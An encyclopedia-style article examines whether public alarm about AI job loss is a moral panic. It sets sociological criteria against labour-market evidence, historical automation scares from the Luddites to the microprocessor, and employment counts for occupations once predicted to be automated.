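# Moral panic about AI job loss: public alarm and the labour-market record

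## What a moral panic is and how effects on jobs are measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code, audio or video in response to a request. It reached a mass public in less than a year. Image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion opened to general users in mid-2022, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its stronger model GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Many people came to fear that the software would take their jobs, first in creative and technical work. Some observers have described public anxiety about AI as a moral panic, a sociologists' term for a burst of hostile and widely shared concern that is out of proportion to the threat. Whether the term fits the fear of job loss is an empirical question, because the fear may have been greater than the effects warranted, in proportion to them or less than they warranted. Answering it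 requires a definition of panic that evidence could contradict and a way to separate AI's effect on work from other changes in the labour market after 2022.

### Cohen's definition and the five criteria

The sociologist Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) studied the British reaction to skirmishes in seaside towns between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In Cohen's account, a moral panic begins when a condition, an episode or a group of people "emerges to become defined as a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media present the threat in stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians oppose it, accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and eventually the condition disappears, sinks from view or gets worse. The "folk devils" of the title are the people who take the blame.

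Cohen later stressed that calling something a moral panic does not mean that nothing happened. It implies that people have exaggerated the problem, either relative to reliable evidence about it or relative to other, more serious problems. For AI, these two comparisons could lead to different conclusions. Worry about translators' incomes might be in proportion to what happened to translators and still seem excessive compared with the damage of an ordinary recession.

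In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda defined moral panic by five criteria. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) describes them alongside Cohen's step-by-step model. The right-hand column below applies each criterion to AI and jobs.

| Criterion | General meaning | What would meet it for AI and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Worry rises above its earlier level, as polls, media coverage and lobbying show | More workers expect AI to take their job, and more news stories discuss it, than before ChatGPT |
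| Hostility | People single out an enemy whose conduct threatens society | Workers and commentators denounce AI companies, or the employers and clients who use the software, as wrongdoers |
| Consensus | Society, or a definite section of it, agrees that the threat is real, serious and the wrongdoers' fault | Most people in an occupation, or across many occupations, hold this view of AI |
| Disproportionality | Concern exceeds what the objective harm would justify | The losses people feared by a given date are clearly larger than the losses on record by then |
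| Volatility | The panic erupts suddenly and soon subsides | Worry and coverage jump after a release and fall away within months, whatever happens to employment |

Concern and volatility are the easiest to check, because pollsters repeat their questions and several researchers have counted news stories. But counting every story that expresses fear of AI would overstate the alarm about jobs. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) collects the fears that circulated after the launch, and many had nothing to do with employment. An open letter of March 2023, for example, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and other writers warned of the end of civilisation.

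Worry about AI may not meet the hostility test for a moral panic. In *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, Goode (2008) finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, and therefore rejects the comparison with natural disasters. People who think AI will arrive regardless of who is to blame may be very worried without being in a moral panic. In *On the concept of moral panic*, Garland (2008) similarly distinguishes disapproval of a moral threat from fearful uncertainty about a material hazard. A translator who fears for next month's rent is mostly worried about a material hazard. An illustrator who is angry that a company trained its software on other people's drawings without asking is nearer to Cohen's case. Garland adds that the distinction often blurs, because fears about danger tend to end in arguments about how people ought to live.

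*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that alarm about AI departs from the classic model of a moral panic because the industry elites who sell the technology cultivate the alarm. One prominent warning came from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in May 2025 that a significant share of entry-level jobs might disappear. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), mentions his remark as part of the renewed debate. Garland describes an earlier commercial attempt to provoke a panic, by record producers who wanted free publicity from alarm about the drug Ecstasy at raves. A warning may still be correct when the person giving it has a commercial interest in it.

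### The cycle of technology panics

Earlier scares about technology give some grounds for suspicion. The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a pattern with four stages:

1. Panic creation: a new technology spreads, and people link it to some social change that already troubles them.
2. Political outsourcing: politicians take up the worry, often to their own advantage, and leave the search for answers to scientists.
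3. Wheel reinvention: researchers start again from basic questions, because they have no theory that would carry over what they learned about the previous technology.
4. No progress and a new panic: results come too slowly to guide policy, a newer technology draws everyone's attention, and the cycle restarts.

Radio is one of Orben's examples. Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for children's maladjustment. Legislators restricted the comics, but adolescent aggression continued, and concern shifted to television. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* raises the possibility that at least some current concerns about AI will likewise fade as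 people get used to the technology.

The pattern applies only partly to jobs. Orben's cases concern children's leisure and harms such as addiction and aggression, whose causes researchers found hard to establish. Job losses are easier to count, and labour economists already had a theory of how machines affect work. More importantly, in Orben's account evidence never calms the worry, and people instead start worrying about a newer technology. If alarm about AI and jobs faded, that would show volatility but would be very weak evidence of whether the alarm had been right.

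Slow research can also miss real harms. Orben and J Nathan Matias of Cornell University have since argued that online technologies, including AI, change too fast for scientists to gauge their harms in time, according to *Harmful effects of digital tech* from St John's College, Cambridge. If they are right, finding no harm in the first year or two is weak evidence that there was none.

### The objection to disproportionality

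Critics of the concept have focused on the fourth criterion, because judging a reaction disproportionate requires knowing the size of the threat. Garland observes that disputes about this tend to be intractable because they usually concern a potential threat as well as actual conduct. In late 2022, nearly all of generative AI's threat to employment was potential. Nobody knew how many illustrators would lose work, so nobody could show that their worry was excessive. Anyone who called the worry a panic was also forecasting that the losses would be small, but could use the label without defending that forecast.

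Sociologists have mistaken real problems for moral panics before. Garland describes how many criminologists in the 1970s used moral panic analysis to dismiss claims that crime was rising. Recorded crime kept rising, and by the end of the decade Jock Young, possibly the first writer to use the phrase "moral panic" in print, was among those urging colleagues to take crime seriously. Philip Jenkins, who wrote several books on moral panics, set out to debunk the fear of child pornography on the internet but concluded after investigating that the problem was substantial and neglected.

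Goode answers that disproportion can be measured and that the critics contradict themselves. Writing about the American reaction to LSD in the 1960s, they claim that nobody can compare concern with threat, but also that the concern was a rational response to the threat, which is itself a comparison. Goode's clues to disproportion include stories of harm that turn out to be false, rare outcomes presented as typical, and words such as "epidemic" and "plague". The first two are more useful for AI job loss, because reporters can check whether a story about a replaced worker is true and statisticians can check whether it is typical. Heated language is a weaker clue because people also use it about real disasters.

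Cohen more usefully replies that ordinary social science can usually test the factual core of a claim, though he concedes that questions of symbolism and emotion do not reduce to statistics. If about 200 people a year enter a country on false asylum claims, talk of a country flooded with bogus asylum seekers is out of proportion. Cohen explicitly extends this scrutiny to "extrapolations to the future", which would include AI forecasts that give a date and a number. For example, "Half of commercial illustrators will lose their main income by the end of 2025" can be checked in 2026. The record since 2022 can neither confirm nor refute "AI will eventually take most jobs", because that forecast has no date.

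A worker who in 2023 estimated a one-in-five chance of losing their job within two years was not wrong just because they kept it. Such estimates can be tested across a group. If a hundred workers each gave that estimate and were right on average, about twenty should have lost their jobs in that time.

### How automation changes the demand for labour

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. In this model, new technology changes the demand for labour in three ways. When a machine takes over a task that people used to do, the displacement effect lowers workers' share of income. Through the productivity effect, cheaper production lowers prices, customers buy more, and firms need more labour for the tasks that machines do not do. Finally, technology can create new tasks in which people have the advantage.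 This reinstatement effect always raises both the demand for labour and workers' share of income.

The designer at a hypothetical print shop spends four hours on each of ten café flyers a week, or forty hours in total. Software then cuts the work to one hour a flyer. At ten orders a week, the shop now needs only ten hours of design, so displacement has removed thirty. But flyers also cost less, so more cafés want them. If orders rise to twenty-five a week, the shop needs twenty-five hours, and the productivity effect has restored fifteen. If customers also start to ask for a new product, such as a flyer that changes with the day's menu, and this takes a person ten hours a week, the total rises to thirty-five hours, five fewer than at the start. With forty flyer orders instead of twenty-five, the total would be fifty hours, and the shop would be hiring. The cafés may also spend what they save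 on flyers elsewhere, which creates work outside design.

The effect on jobs therefore depends largely on how far the price falls. If the software costs almost as much as the hours it saves, the price of a flyer barely moves, orders stay at ten, and little new work replaces the thirty lost hours. Acemoglu and Restrepo use this reasoning to conclude, contrary to popular debate, that the "brilliant" automation technologies are not the main threat to workers.

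Reinstatement and productivity growth do not always offset displacement fully or on time. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that people who lose work may also be unemployed for a time or lack the skills for new openings, and that most economic models leave out these frictions. Their review found no academic work that systematically predicts new occupations and few studies that assess job creation at all, so estimates from this kind of research can easily include lost work but omit new work.

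### Four outcomes that people confuse

A report that AI has "hit" an occupation can refer to changed tasks, lower earnings, slower hiring or job losses, and any of these can happen without the others. At a translation agency, for example, staff might correct machine drafts instead of translating from scratch. The agency might reduce earnings by paying less per page for corrections or sending its freelancers fewer pages. It might also hire less, by not replacing a translator who retires, or dismiss people.

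Much of the early evidence covered only tasks, not jobs. Economists rate occupations by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues caution that these ratings measure technical feasibility but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether firms adopt the software. Across the studies in the review, AI raised productivity by roughly 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments. A copywriter who works a third faster could take on more clients, earn less per piece or lose the job, but the experiments end too early to show which happens.

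The usual employment statistics also miss much of the effect on jobs. A freelancer who loses half their clients normally still counts as employed. A firm with 100 staff, ten of whom leave each year (a separation rate of 10 per cent), can shrink to 90 in a year without dismissing anybody if it doesn't replace them. The people affected are then those who were never hired, many of them early-career workers, whom this research usually defines as those aged 22 to 25. An analyst who looks only at layoffs is much more likely to judge the alarm excessive than one who looks at freelance income or junior hiring.

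### Difference-in-differences

Whatever the outcome, a fall after November 2022 does not show that AI caused it. Researchers mostly deal with this through difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose that freelancers whose work is exposed to AI averaged 10 jobs a month before ChatGPT and 8.5 after it, while other freelancers on the same platform went from 10 to 9.5. The estimated effect is

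(8.5 − 10) − (9.5 − 10) = −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1

or one job a month for each exposed freelancer. The other half-job of the decline also happened to people whom AI supposedly did not touch, so the method assigns it to something else, perhaps a weaker economy.

The estimate is relative, so its accuracy depends on the comparison group. If copywriters who lose work start bidding on the other freelancers' jobs, part of the comparison group's decline is also an effect of AI. The estimate will then be inaccurate for the exposed group and leave out the harm to the other freelancers.

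The main assumption, called parallel trends, is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Nobody can observe this directly. If exposed freelancers were going to lose an extra 0.6 of a job a month anyway, the true effect in the example is −0.4, and the method's estimate is more than twice as large. The best available check is whether the two groups moved together before the release.

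*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) used American unemployment insurance records to measure the risk of unemployment by occupation and place. It found that the risk began to rise in AI-exposed occupations in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released to the public. The paper calls the launch a "faulty natural experiment" for studying AI's effect on jobs. AI could still have deepened the decline later, but a study whose "before" period starts in the summer of 2022 would miss that the decline had already begun.

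## Alarms about machines and jobs from the Luddites to the microchip

Before AI, there were four large alarms about machines and jobs. The first included the distress of the handloom weavers of northern England, and the others came around 1930, 1960 and 1980. None of the four ended in permanent mass unemployment, and commentators on AI often cite them all as false alarms, but some of the people who worked with the old tools were right to be afraid, the weavers most of all. In the weavers' case, as with ChatGPT, it is hard to separate the machine's effect from a decline that had already begun.

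### The Luddites and the handloom weavers, 1811 to the 1830s

From 1811 to 1816, English textile workers who called themselves Luddites raided mills and workshops and smashed machines. Food was expensive after bad harvests and years of war with France. The violence peaked in 1812, when one mill owner shot four Luddites dead, attackers assassinated another owner, and a new law made destroying mill equipment a capital crime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When the Luddites Fought Back*.

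Fear of being replaced by machines was only one of the Luddites' grievances. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) argue in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* that later writers greatly exaggerated it. In Nottingham, where the riots began, workers objected mainly to low wages and working practices. In Lancashire, machines were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. The clearest opponents of mechanisation were Yorkshire's wool-croppers, who finished cloth by hand.

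Cotton handloom weavers, most of whom worked at home or in small workshops, suffered a longer and better documented loss. The figures below come from *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Wages are in old pence (d), 240 to the pound.

| | 1806 | 1820 | Early 1830s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 | 200,000 to 250,000 |
| Their average weekly wage | 240d | 99d | 75d (1830) |
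| Power looms in Britain | very few | 14,150 | at least 100,000 (1833) |

Consumer prices rose by about 10 per cent between the early 1800s and the 1820s, so the weavers' real wages more than halved. They earned twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806 but less by 1820. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly income would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. A count of jobs would not have shown this decline, because the number of weavers grew by about 30 per cent while their pay fell by 59 per cent.

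The timing of the collapse suggests that it had other causes besides the power loom, to which Acemoglu and Johnson attribute it. In 1820 there were still about seventeen handloom weavers for every power loom, and the first power looms had hardly been faster than a handloom. Weaving was easy to learn, and cheap yarn from the new spinning machines had drawn thousands of people into it during the boom of 1780 to 1800. Too many weavers were probably competing for work before power looms took much of it. Power looms then ended any chance of recovery. By the mid-1820s they were up to seven and a half times as productive as handlooms. Few weavers could have moved into the factories, since power-loom weaving employed only about 11,000 people in 1820.

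Hand-spinners had lost their work to machines a generation earlier. Workers attacked spinning machines in the 1770s, but the protests stopped after 1779. Many economists of the time concluded that machinery did no lasting harm, because weaving seemed to have absorbed the displaced spinners. Schneider disputes this in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. Hand-spinning had employed about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the British population, and nearly all of them were women. In 1834, when factory spinning had entirely taken over, 1,563 parishes answered a government survey on poor relief, and 34 per cent of them reported little or irregular work for women, while 14 per cent reported none. Schneider also compared the answers with notes that the writer Arthur Young had made in some of the same places around 1770. Women's work was scarce or irregular in only one of those places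 when Young wrote, but in half of them by the 1830s.

Mokyr and colleagues, writing a decade before Schneider's study, argue that there was no large-scale technological unemployment during the Industrial Revolution. They point out that working-class leaders complained of long factory hours, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of work. But village women could have been out of work in winter while factory hands worked long hours. Schneider's sources record whether a parish had work, not how many people lacked it, and other changes in farming may also have reduced women's employment. Several parishes, however, mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

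The economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery during the weavers' decline. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in which he called the substitution of machinery for labour "often very injurious" to labourers. He reasoned that employers pay for machines out of the same funds as wages. An employer with £1,000 for wages who spends £400 on a machine would have £600 left to pay workers, even if the machine raised profits. Ricardo expected the higher profits to increase saving and eventually the demand for labour. He still opposed any restriction on machinery because he thought it would send capital abroad.

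Acemoglu and Johnson think events changed Ricardo's mind, since he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief while the weavers were protesting. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, also describe a rival view, that the lesser-known economist John Barton persuaded him.

Workers outside weaving also waited a long time to benefit from the new machines. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years wages rose by 123 per cent, faster than output. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer data on output and found a smaller gap. From 1770 to 1820, output per worker grew by about 16 per cent and real wages by about 12 per cent. Wages then fell behind but had nearly caught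 up by 1850, and labour's share of national income hardly changed. Crafts therefore attributes slow wage growth more to slow productivity growth than to a transfer of income from workers to employers. By either estimate, the average worker gained very little in the first fifty years.

The alarm faded gradually. Mokyr and colleagues describe the end of the cottage trades as largely "a one-generation affair", and after 1840 more of those who had lost their livelihoods could emigrate to North America. The weavers' children could become engineers or telegraph operators. By then living standards were clearly rising, and in the late nineteenth century most economists stopped discussing what they had called the "machinery question".

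### Technological unemployment and the Depression, 1928 to 1940

On 26 February 1928 the *New York Times* ran the headline "March of the machine makes idle hands". The reporter, Evan Clark, argued that Americans could now make more than they could consume and that machines were pushing men out of the factories. History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History* calls this overstated, because national unemployment was only 4.2 per cent.

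The economist Sumner Slichter had made a similar argument in the *New Republic* earlier that month and probably coined the term "technological unemployment", according to Küsters and Schneider. Slichter had noticed that factories and railways were employing fewer people. Because business cycles seemed better controlled than before, he expected the remaining problem, unemployment caused by technical progress, to be permanent. The stock market crashed twenty months later, and the worst cyclical slump of the century followed.

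The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the term "technological unemployment" famous in "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", an essay he first gave as lectures in 1928 and published in 1930, after a decade of poor economic performance in Britain. He called it a "new disease" that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought the disease was "a temporary phase of maladjustment", and forecast that in 2030 people would be rich enough to work perhaps fifteen hours a week. Writers often quote "new disease" as a prophecy of mass joblessness, and Küsters and Schneider find that later authors frequently confuse Keynes's diagnosis with his forecast.

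The Depression seemed to confirm the alarm. In 1931 Albert Einstein blamed machines for the distress. The American Historical Association (2017) reports that President Franklin Roosevelt and others worried about technological unemployment, and that some people called for a "science holiday" to reduce it. Economists disagreed with one another. Ewan Clague, who later became US Commissioner of Labor Statistics, predicted in 1935 that machines would go on displacing workers faster than industry could reabsorb them. Edna Lonigan of the US Department of Labor wrote in 1939 that unemployment had "little to do with machines". She said the price system was failing and not permitting new employment.

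The course of the Depression supports Lonigan. Output collapsed along with employment, whereas firms that were simply replacing workers with machines would have kept producing as much as before. *More than programming?* (2023) attributes the rapid rise in unemployment to finance rather than technology. Firms kept their machines, but the worry about surplus labour disappeared after growth returned, as Mokyr and colleagues note in a summary of their work for LSE.

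Some people did lose their work to machines in these years. Recorded sound replaced musicians, and tractors helped drive many people from farms to cities. The Depression made it much harder for them to find other work. According to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology, Roosevelt was still warning Congress in 1940 that the country had not found a way to employ its surplus labour, and Karl Compton, the president of MIT, publicly disagreed.

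### The automation debate, 1955 to 1966

In the 1950s, automation meant machinery that used sensors and feedback to control itself. The World Economic Forum's *Automation anxiety dates back to the late 16th century* (2020) describes a Ford engine line of about 1950 whose automatic controls performed more than 500 operations. At about the same time, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener predicted unemployment that would make the Depression "seem a pleasant joke". President Dwight Eisenhower dismissed such fears as groundless in 1955. Walter Reuther, the head of the United Auto Workers, hoped that automation would remove the dirtiest jobs and create better ones.

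The alarm grew after the recession of 1958, because unemployment remained high when the economy recovered. It touched 7 per cent in the early 1960s, according to Akst's *Automation Anxiety*. In 1963 *Life* magazine pictured a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace, and reported that American firms were using 180 of them. If each machine had replaced 18 people, 3,240 workers would have been replaced in a country with tens of millions. A union official at one plant nevertheless predicted that 60 per cent of the members there would lose their jobs unless the working week became shorter.

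In March 1964 a group of 35 mostly left-wing intellectuals, activists and technologists sent President Lyndon Johnson an open letter known as the Triple Revolution memorandum. Its signatories included the economist Robert Heilbroner and the chemist Linus Pauling. According to an essay in The American Interest, productivity had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year for three years, and the signatories expected it to grow faster still. Unemployment was also high, so they concluded that machines must have displaced the unemployed. They thought the economy could soon support everyone whether or not they worked, and asked for a guaranteed income.

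Expansionist economists blamed unemployment on weak demand and thought the government could put most of the unemployed back to work by spending more or cutting taxes. Structuralists thought automation was the main cause. If automation had left many of the unemployed without usable skills, extra spending would mainly push up prices while jobs for skilled workers went unfilled.

Spending on the Vietnam War then raised demand, and unemployment fell from 5.6 per cent in 1963 to 3.4 per cent later in the decade. The war also took young men out of the civilian labour force, so new jobs do not explain the whole fall. But the fall was still far larger than the structuralist view would suggest, and it happened while firms were buying more computers.

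Johnson's National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress reported in 1966, when employers were already worrying about a shortage of labour. On the idea that the economy was about to be transformed, its members wrote: "We dissent from this view." They had surveyed the 36 largest industries and expected no automation at all in 16 of them over the following decade. They also thought that the jump in productivity was less significant than it had looked and had other causes besides technology. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) quotes their conclusion that technology destroys jobs "but not work". The American economy has added over 70 million jobs since 1964, by the count in *More than programming?*

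The commission acknowledged that technological change was "a major factor in the displacement and temporary unemployment of particular workers", and found that unemployment was concentrated among people with little education or skill. Many of them fared worse than "temporary" implied. Akst cites an estimate that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 per cent after inflation between 1969 and 2009. The earnings of men without a high school diploma, who were among the workers that most concerned the commission, fell by 66 per cent. Trade and greater competition for jobs also contributed to these losses, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects from those of machines.

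By then the public debate was over. It had stopped abruptly in the mid-1960s, as unemployment fell and the war and civil rights drew people's attention. According to *The American Interest*, automation began to take a heavy toll on American industry only after the recession of 1973–74.

### The microprocessor, from the late 1970s to the early 1980s

The microprocessor put the core of a computer on a single chip, making it cheap enough to build into office equipment and factory machines. Many workers began to worry about their jobs in the 1970s, and the British Prime Minister, James Callaghan, asked a think tank to investigate how the technology might affect employment, as Pessimists Archive records. The *New York Times* later warned readers that robots threatened their jobs. White-collar workers worried too, as they had in the 1960s.

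Some forecasts from this period were modest. According to Mabry and Sharplin's *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?*, the Upjohn Institute for Employment Research predicted in 1983 that the United States would have between 50,000 and 100,000 industrial robots by 1990, with a net loss of about 100,000 jobs. That loss was roughly one American job in a thousand, yet Mabry and Sharplin cite the forecast as an example of renewed concern about widespread unemployment.

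Unemployment did rise steeply in Britain and the United States in the early 1980s, but both countries were in deep recessions, and a sudden rise fits a recession better than the gradual adoption of a technology. Americans mostly blamed Japanese imports for the loss of factory jobs. The consultancy McKinsey later estimated that the personal computer created 16 million net new American jobs in its first four decades, mostly outside the technology industry. But from the mid-1970s, wage gains went disproportionately to people at the top and bottom of the pay scale, while those in the middle had jobs that were easier to automate.

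This alarm did not end clearly, as the earlier one had in 1966. Personal computers and the internet became popular, and by the 1990s many writers were describing them as tools for liberation and creativity. The fear of joblessness returned in books such as Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995). Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader's prediction that within thirty years as little as 2 per cent of the world's labour force would be needed to produce all the goods people wanted. The prediction had not come true by 2025.

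### How accurate economists were

Mokyr and colleagues compared economists' predictions, mainly from the late eighteenth century to the Depression, with what happened. They found that predictions of widespread technological unemployment were "by and large, wrong", but that most leading economists had not made them. As early as 1767, James Steuart argued that machines would put people out of work only if they were introduced very suddenly, and then only for a time. Around 1900, Knut Wicksell and J. B. Clark still held much the same view, that displacement was real but temporary.

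They were less accurate about how long the harm to workers would last. John Stuart Mill doubted in 1848 that improvements in production often harmed the working class as a whole, "even temporarily". By many estimates, though, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the productivity gains of the Industrial Revolution, so a promise of long-run improvement would have been little use to a weaver who was thirty in 1810.

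Economists also largely failed to foresee where new work would come from. They saw that machines would need mechanics and factories would need supervisors, but they missed the new products that would create whole industries. This made the future look worse than it turned out to be, and research on AI can repeat the mistake if it counts lost work but not new work.

Keynes was right that living standards would rise greatly but has so far been wrong about the fifteen-hour week. He had some reason to expect shorter hours, since the working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and at that rate it would have reached about 25 hours by 2015. In 1965 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Yet around the same time he called automation a "bogeyman" that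 distracted people from real problems such as poverty. He was badly wrong about what machines could soon do but largely right about employment.

Whether economists were right about technological unemployment also depends on how the term is defined. Küsters and Schneider examined all 153 articles that use it in twelve leading economics journals and found that most definitions were brief and imprecise. Some writers mean a higher unemployment rate for the whole economy, while others include members of a single occupation who lose their work, even if they later find something else. The economists who dismissed the fear were mostly right by the first definition, but Schneider's spinners are strong evidence against them by the second. The weavers fit neither definition well, because most of them still had work but were paid far less for it.

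### Whether alarm follows unemployment or technology

Several historians of these alarms think hard times cause them more than machines do. Mokyr and colleagues observe that worries about technology have often appeared when growth was weak, and *The American Interest* finds that the mood of the automation debate followed the economy. Küsters and Schneider show from the Google Books collection that the phrase "technological unemployment" came into frequent use in English-language books during the 1920s and the Depression. In the 1960s, too, the alarm grew when unemployment was high and ended when it fell, although computers were becoming more common throughout.

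Technology alone poorly explains the timing of the alarm. When the automation debate ended, the United States had only about 16,000 computers. The first industrial robot had gone into use at a General Motors plant in 1961, but it attracted little notice and few manufacturers wanted one. Automation did most of its damage to factory workers later, when the public was worried about other things.

But alarm can also begin while unemployment is low. In 1927, when the American rate was 3.9 per cent, James Davis, the US Secretary of Labor, dwelt in a speech on the jobs that machines were destroying, as the Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) recounts. The *New York Times* headline appeared the next year, when the rate was 4.2 per cent. These rates are later estimates that nobody had at the time. Slichter could see employment falling in factories and on railways, so the alarm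 may have followed job losses in particular industries that the national rate concealed. That does not explain Rifkin's book, which came out when American employment was strong.

Public alarm has also varied widely at nearly the same unemployment rate. Killingsworth (1979) notes that the rate was 5.6 per cent when the chairman of the President's Council of Economic Advisers discussed unemployment in 1963, and 5.7 per cent when a later chairman did so in 1978. In 1963 the automation scare was at its midpoint. By 1978 automation was no longer a leading public issue in the United States, even though the later chairman was more willing than the earlier one to blame structural problems.

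Unemployment therefore seems to have more effect on how far an alarm spreads and how long it lasts than on whether it begins. This is uncertain, because four episodes are few and people who look for old alarms can find them in almost any period. Pessimists Archive has examples from every decade since the 1920s, in booms as well as slumps. Americans were worrying about robots again in the late 2010s, with unemployment at 3.6 per cent. Unemployment was also low when ChatGPT appeared, so a weak labour market cannot explain why the fear of generative AI began.

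## What happened to occupations that machines were expected to replace

Unemployment rates show only whether predicted job losses happened across the economy as a whole. In the 2010s, when self-driving cars and image recognition revived fears of automation, researchers began to name the occupations they thought were at risk. Later employment counts show what happened to many of those occupations.

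### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

The best-known estimate comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk of computerisation. The two Oxford researchers reached the figure in four steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations 1 or 0, according to whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of the job's tasks if enough data were available. They chose the occupations they felt surest about.
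2. They described each occupation by nine scores from O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor. The scores covered the abilities they thought hardest to automate: dexterity and work in cramped spaces, originality and fine arts, and social skills such as persuasion and caring for others.
3. They trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labels and used it to estimate a probability of computerisation for all 702 occupations in their data, which employed 138 million people.
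4. They classed an occupation as high-risk if its probability was above 0.7, and added up everyone who worked in those occupations.

In the last step, an occupation with a million workers adds all of them to the high-risk count if it scores 0.71 and none if it scores 0.69. The 47 per cent is therefore the share of people who worked in high-scoring occupations, not the share of jobs that would disappear. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", since that would also depend on wages, regulation and public acceptance. But they also wrote that they expected these jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", so readers had some reason to take the number for a forecast.

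The classifier was tested by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the labels were consistent with the nine scores, but not that they were right, because most of these jobs had not yet faced the technology.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, put the American figure at only 9 per cent. They objected that people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent chance of computerisation, but in a survey of what workers actually did, about three-quarters of these clerks worked in teams or dealt with people face to face. Arntz and colleagues therefore estimated the risk from each worker's own tasks, and found that most people in the "high-risk" occupations did something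 that was hard to automate. The gap between Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent and the later 9 per cent comes mainly from this change of method, and much less from disagreement about what machines could do.

Generative AI has since weakened assumptions behind both estimates. In the best-known ranking, Frey and Osborne placed most arts and media jobs in the low-risk group and thought highly creative occupations unlikely to be automated for decades. Illustrators and writers, whom they had rated low-risk, were among the first to fear generative AI. The lower estimate depends partly on the assumption that dealing with other people protects a job, which is less certain now that chatbots can hold a conversation.

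### Ten years of employment counts

In a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel (2022) collected 27 occupations that widely cited works on automation had used as examples, and compared their employment with the bureau's ten-year projections. Ten of them, including truck drivers and financial advisers, allowed a fairly clean test of the effects of AI and robots because earlier computers had probably had little effect on them. Employment in these ten grew by 13.9 per cent between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6 per cent for all jobs. Employment in the other seventeen, which older software and the internet had probably already affected, grew by 2.7 per cent. Growth in individual occupations varied far more than these group figures.

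| Occupation (United States) | Jobs in 2008 | Jobs in 2018 | Actual change | Projected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 50,900 | 76,100 | +49% | +22% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,252,400 | 2,972,600 | +32% | +18% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,798,400 | 1,958,800 | +9% | +13% |
| Reporters and news analysts | 69,300 | 49,700 | −28% | −6% |
| Computer programmers | 426,700 | 250,300 | −41% | −3% |
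| Telemarketers | 341,600 | 167,700 | −51% | −11% |

Handel found little evidence that job loss was speeding up in general. For 47 per cent of all jobs to disappear in twenty years, the average occupation would have to shrink by more than a quarter every decade. Between 1999 and 2018 only 15 per cent of occupations shrank that fast, and they had held 9 per cent of jobs.

The bureau expected the 27 occupations together to grow by 7.8 per cent, and they grew by 7.5 per cent. Its projections were much less accurate for the occupations that shrank most. It expected the country to lose about 12,000 programming jobs, but the country lost 176,000. Its 2008 projection for telemarketers was also far too optimistic. The number of programmers had already fallen by 30 per cent in the previous decade, and the number of telemarketers by 37 per cent, so the AI of the 2010s was probably not the main cause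 of the later losses.

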